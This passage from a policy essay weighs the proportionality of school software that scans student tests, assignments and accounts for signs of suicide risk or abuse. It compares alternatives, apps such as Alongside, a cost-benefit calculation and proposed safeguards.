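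Tip lines rely on friends instead of software. Many states have an anonymous phone line or website where trained staff assess reports and pass on urgent ones, according to NBCC. A tip line suits a case like that of Nicole Eisel, whose death led to the Maryland ruling on counselors' duties, because she had told her friends what she intended. It can't help a student who has told nobody, and anonymous callers can report a classmate out of spite.

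Schools could also spend the money on counselors. Lawrence's first contract with Gaggle cost $162,000, enough to pay a counselor for about two years at an assumed $80,000 a year. A counselor can help students who never write anything alarming, and without one, a student may get no help after an alert. Collins and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by the American Civil Liberties Union that millions of American students attended schools with no counselor, nurse, psychologist or social worker.

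Prevention lessons don't require anyone to read a student's private writing, and they have better evidence than monitoring. *Community-based mental health interventions for reducing youth suicidal thoughts and behaviours* reviews 13 studies, five of which looked at programs that schools gave to every student. These programs included Youth Aware of Mental Health, the role-play course that SEYLE tested, and Sources of Strength, which trains students to encourage their classmates to seek help.

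These alternatives make it harder to show that account monitoring is necessary, because a district could try several of them before scanning any drafts. They weaken the case for test screening less, because a school counselor can't respond to a plea that is unread in a testing company's database.

### Software that asks the student first

Alongside is a wellness app for students in grades four to 12, with a chatbot that teaches ways of coping with problems. The company's software checks everything students type for signs of self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse or harassment. Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025), in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, describe what happens when it finds something:

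1. The chatbot tells the student it is concerned about a risk of serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly.
2. If the student says yes, it asks whether the danger is to the student, to someone else or from someone else.
3. It asks questions about how serious the danger is, gives the student a crisis number such as 988, and helps the student write a safety plan.
4. At the same time, the system emails and texts school staff.
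5. If the student says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

This improves on most monitoring. Students know their chats are confidential unless they reveal a danger, so an alert is less of a surprise. They can correct a misunderstanding before the school hears about it, and those in danger get some help at once, even at midnight.

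The student's control is limited, however. The software has already read the message when it asks the question, and answering no sends the chat to a stranger. If a student reports having thought about self-harm on the app's wellness questionnaire, the app immediately sends an alert with the student's name, without asking first. A company could reasonably insist on a second look, since a suicidal student may say no. But it should tell students plainly that answering no doesn't keep the chat private.

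The evidence for the app is thin. Cohen and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, studied students at five schools in Texas and New Mexico. Parents could opt their children out, and none did. Distress fell slightly after a month among 43 students, but did not fall significantly after three months among 85. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the app's effect from ordinary changes in distress, or show whether asking first improves the alerts.

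Neolth, a similar app, has a clinician review a flag before the school is notified, instead of asking the student. *A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills*, the plan for a study of the app, allows about 30 minutes for the clinician to do this and notify the school. A fast professional review seems safer than waiting up to 24 hours after a student has said no.

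In a state test, it would be difficult to ask a student what she meant before alerting her school. Cambium scanned answers within an hour in 2022–23, and by then many students would have left the room. A question during the test could upset a student or ruin her concentration. Instead, an adult at the school can begin the first conversation with the student by asking what she meant.

### Applying the test to four cases

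| | Aim | Suitability | Necessity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory state test, with human review | Passes if limited to danger | Passes, on weak evidence | Passes where nobody else reads the answers | Passes with safeguards |
| Class assignment platform | Passes if limited to danger | Doubtful, because of false alarms | Usually fails, since a teacher reads the work | Depends on whether it covers drafts |
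| Round-the-clock account monitoring | Passes if limited to danger | Some cases found, but no good evidence of benefit | Not shown | Fails on present evidence |
| Account monitoring with night alerts to police | Passes for immediate danger to life | Doubtful | Fails as a routine | Fails as a routine |

Software that monitors answers on a state test evidently finds alarming responses, and it is reasonable to expect that some of the students who wrote them will get help. If people still score every answer promptly, the state can train them to spot these responses and has little need for the software. If a machine does the scoring, nothing else is likely to find a plea for help in the middle of an essay. The intrusion is also small, and it ends with the test.

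The screening would no longer be proportionate if a state followed up its alerts and found that hardly any had led to help that the student wasn't already getting. A few bad interviews would not be enough to show this, since a state can train its interviewers better.

On an assignment platform, the less intrusive measure is usually to rely on the teacher, who knows the student and knows, for example, that the assignment was to write a horror story. Software adds a second check based on less information. Homework set off many of the alerts that Lawrence officials dismissed. Collins and colleagues describe a case in Minneapolis in which Gaggle flagged the word "suicidal" in a student's mental health exercise, a document called "mental health problems workbook".

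Whether monitoring is proportionate depends mainly on how soon a person reads the work. If a teacher takes three weeks to mark essays, or leaves the marking to software, the platform begins to resemble a state test in this respect. Scanning submitted work could then be proportionate, provided that the teacher or a counselor sees any flag first. Scanning drafts would still not be justified.

A district that monitors student accounts could limit its scanning, for example to shared documents or to school hours. Supporters of monitoring have a serious objection to the limit on hours, which is that it would miss many incidents and so might not achieve the aim equally well. In Minneapolis, about three-quarters of the incidents that the system reported happened outside school hours, according to Collins and colleagues. But that figure counts only what the software reported, and it doesn't show how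 many of the students were in danger or got help.

Monitoring is harder to justify than a test because students live with it for years and many can't avoid it. A good trial could change this assessment, but it would have to show that round-the-clock monitoring reduced suicide attempts or other serious harm more than a cheaper and less intrusive alternative did, such as prevention lessons or another counselor. A comparison with doing nothing wouldn't show whether the monitoring is necessary.

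Sending police to a student's home at night is right if she writes that she has just taken pills and nobody there answers the phone. A district that sends them as a routine treats every late-night sentence about suicide as the same kind of emergency. It could instead pay a counselor to be on call, phone the parents unless home seems unsafe, or use a mental health crisis team where one exists. It would also need a monitoring company that lets the school decide whether to call the police, since O'Daffer and colleagues found that some companies may call them directly.

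This result would change if a trained person who had read the whole message judged that someone's life was in immediate danger and that no one else could get there in time. A remote district may face that situation more often, so it has reason to arrange a backup before it turns the alerts on.

### What the numbers depend on

A rough calculation for test screening can show which missing facts matter most. It covers a million answers and uses Cambium's rates for 2022–23, so reviewers read about 1,900 answers and send 225 alerts. The other inputs are assumptions:

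- A reviewer spends two minutes on each answer, and a school spends three hours on each alert.
- Staff time costs $60 an hour, and the software costs $10,000.
- Each alert concerns a different student, and a third of the alerts concern a student in real danger of suicide.
- Adults didn't already know about a third of those students, roughly the share in the survey of parents by Burke and colleagues.
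- Without help, one in 1,000 of these students would die by suicide within a year, about 14 times the 2003 rate for Americans aged 15 to 19.
- The alert reduces that risk by 20%.
- Preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round figure of the size that American government agencies use.

The reviewing takes about 63 hours and the schools' work 675 hours, so the total cost is roughly $54,000. The benefit is:

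225 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/1,000 × 20% = 0.005 deaths prevented

At $10 million per death prevented, that is worth $50,000, slightly less than the cost. At the volume Cambium scanned that year, screening would prevent about one death every two years. The assumptions could easily be wrong, so this doesn't show that the screening roughly breaks even. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Value of deaths prevented |
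|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts about a student in real danger of suicide | 10% | 33% | 60% | $15,000 to $90,000 |
| Share of those students adults didn't know about | 15% | 33% | 60% | $22,500 to $90,000 |
| Risk of death within a year without help | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | $17,000 to $167,000 |
| Effect of the alert on that risk | 20% higher | 20% lower | 50% lower | –$50,000 to $125,000 |

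Of the four factors, the effect of the alert matters most. It produces the widest range of results, and only it can turn the benefit into a harm, for example when a frightening interview makes a student less willing to talk to anyone again. If the effect is zero, the other three factors make no difference. Better software would hardly change the result, since Cambium's reported recall is already close to 100%.

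The calculation leaves out most of an alert's possible benefits. If one of the 225 alerts ended abuse that nobody had known about, most people would think $54,000 well spent, even if it prevented no deaths. The calculation also leaves out the fear and embarrassment of students whom the school questions for no good reason. The UK Supreme Court calls individual rights and the public interest "incommensurate values", meaning they have no common unit, so we can't weigh them against each other in dollars. But the benefits missing from the calculation also depend on what adults do after the alert.

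A state could replace two of the assumptions with facts within a year by asking schools, for each alert, whether the student was in danger and whether an adult already knew. Measuring the effect of monitoring is harder, because it would be unethical to ignore a confirmed plea for help to create a control group. A state could instead introduce screening in randomly chosen districts first, or compare two ways of responding to an alert. It would have to count outcomes more common than death, such as whether students started treatment and whether they would go to the same adult again.

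### The safeguards that follow

The conclusion that test screening is proportionate depends on conditions that each come from one of the four steps. Collins and colleagues reached many of the same conditions for account monitoring in their report on self-harm, which includes a checklist for school districts.

If a state reads students' answers because students may be in danger, it is justified in looking only for signs of danger. The rubric should therefore cover threats, suicidal thoughts and abuse, but not having tried beer. Collins and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, "narrow and straightforward indicators of imminent self-harm". That is too narrow for monitoring test answers, because it could miss a child whose uncle abuses her but who is in no danger of harming herself.

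The same aim rules out punishment, since the state didn't read the essay to enforce school rules. A school that receives a credible threat may have to keep a student away from others, but it should treat this as protection and end it when the danger has passed. Collins and colleagues warn that punishment discourages students from seeking help, although their checklist doesn't ban punishment.

Monitoring is suitable only if there are people who can judge a flag and respond to it. An untrained reviewer may dismiss an indirect plea for help or escalate harmless ghost stories, and even a correct alert does little good if nobody acts on it in time. Collins and colleagues want counselors, psychologists or social workers in place before a district buys the software, but they set no deadline for a response. For tests, the deadline should be the same day. A district that can't meet it needs backup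 from the state, such as a counselor on call for several districts.

Necessity also limits who else receives the text and how long they keep it. Police should receive it only when somebody has judged that there is an emergency. Collins and colleagues tell districts to check that a vendor's terms don't let the vendor declare an emergency and contact the police on its own. They also recommend deleting sensitive information as soon as the law allows, and praise the Montgomery school district in Maryland for publishing a policy of deleting some student data, such as search histories, every year. Flags that a reviewer rejects could be deleted within days, and those that a school finds to be false alarms by the end of the school year. The school would have to keep records longer when they concern suspected abuse or a student it is still helping.

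Nobody can judge whether monitoring is proportionate without knowing its results. A state should publish how many answers reviewers read, how many alerts they sent, how many of those schools found to be real, and what help followed. It should publish statewide totals, because a small school's count could identify a student. The checklist doesn't call for publishing these figures, but it would let students see the information behind a flag and dispute the conclusion. Collins and colleagues also want families and students to have a say before a district adopts the software, which would have spared Durham and Lawrence some of their disputes.

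Finally, the monitoring should have an end date. The checklist provides for regular reviews to stop unnecessary surveillance, but the monitoring still continues unless someone acts. EDPS (2020) lists an expiry date among the possible safeguards for a measure that isn't yet proportionate. Officials would then have to produce evidence for continuing the monitoring past that date.

Three years would be long enough for a state test to show how often flagged students were in danger and how often help followed. At Cambium's rate, a state that tests 500,000 students a year would send about 2,000 alerts in that time. If the screening ended, pleas for help in machine-scored essays would again go unread, which gives officials a strong reason to collect the evidence before the deadline.
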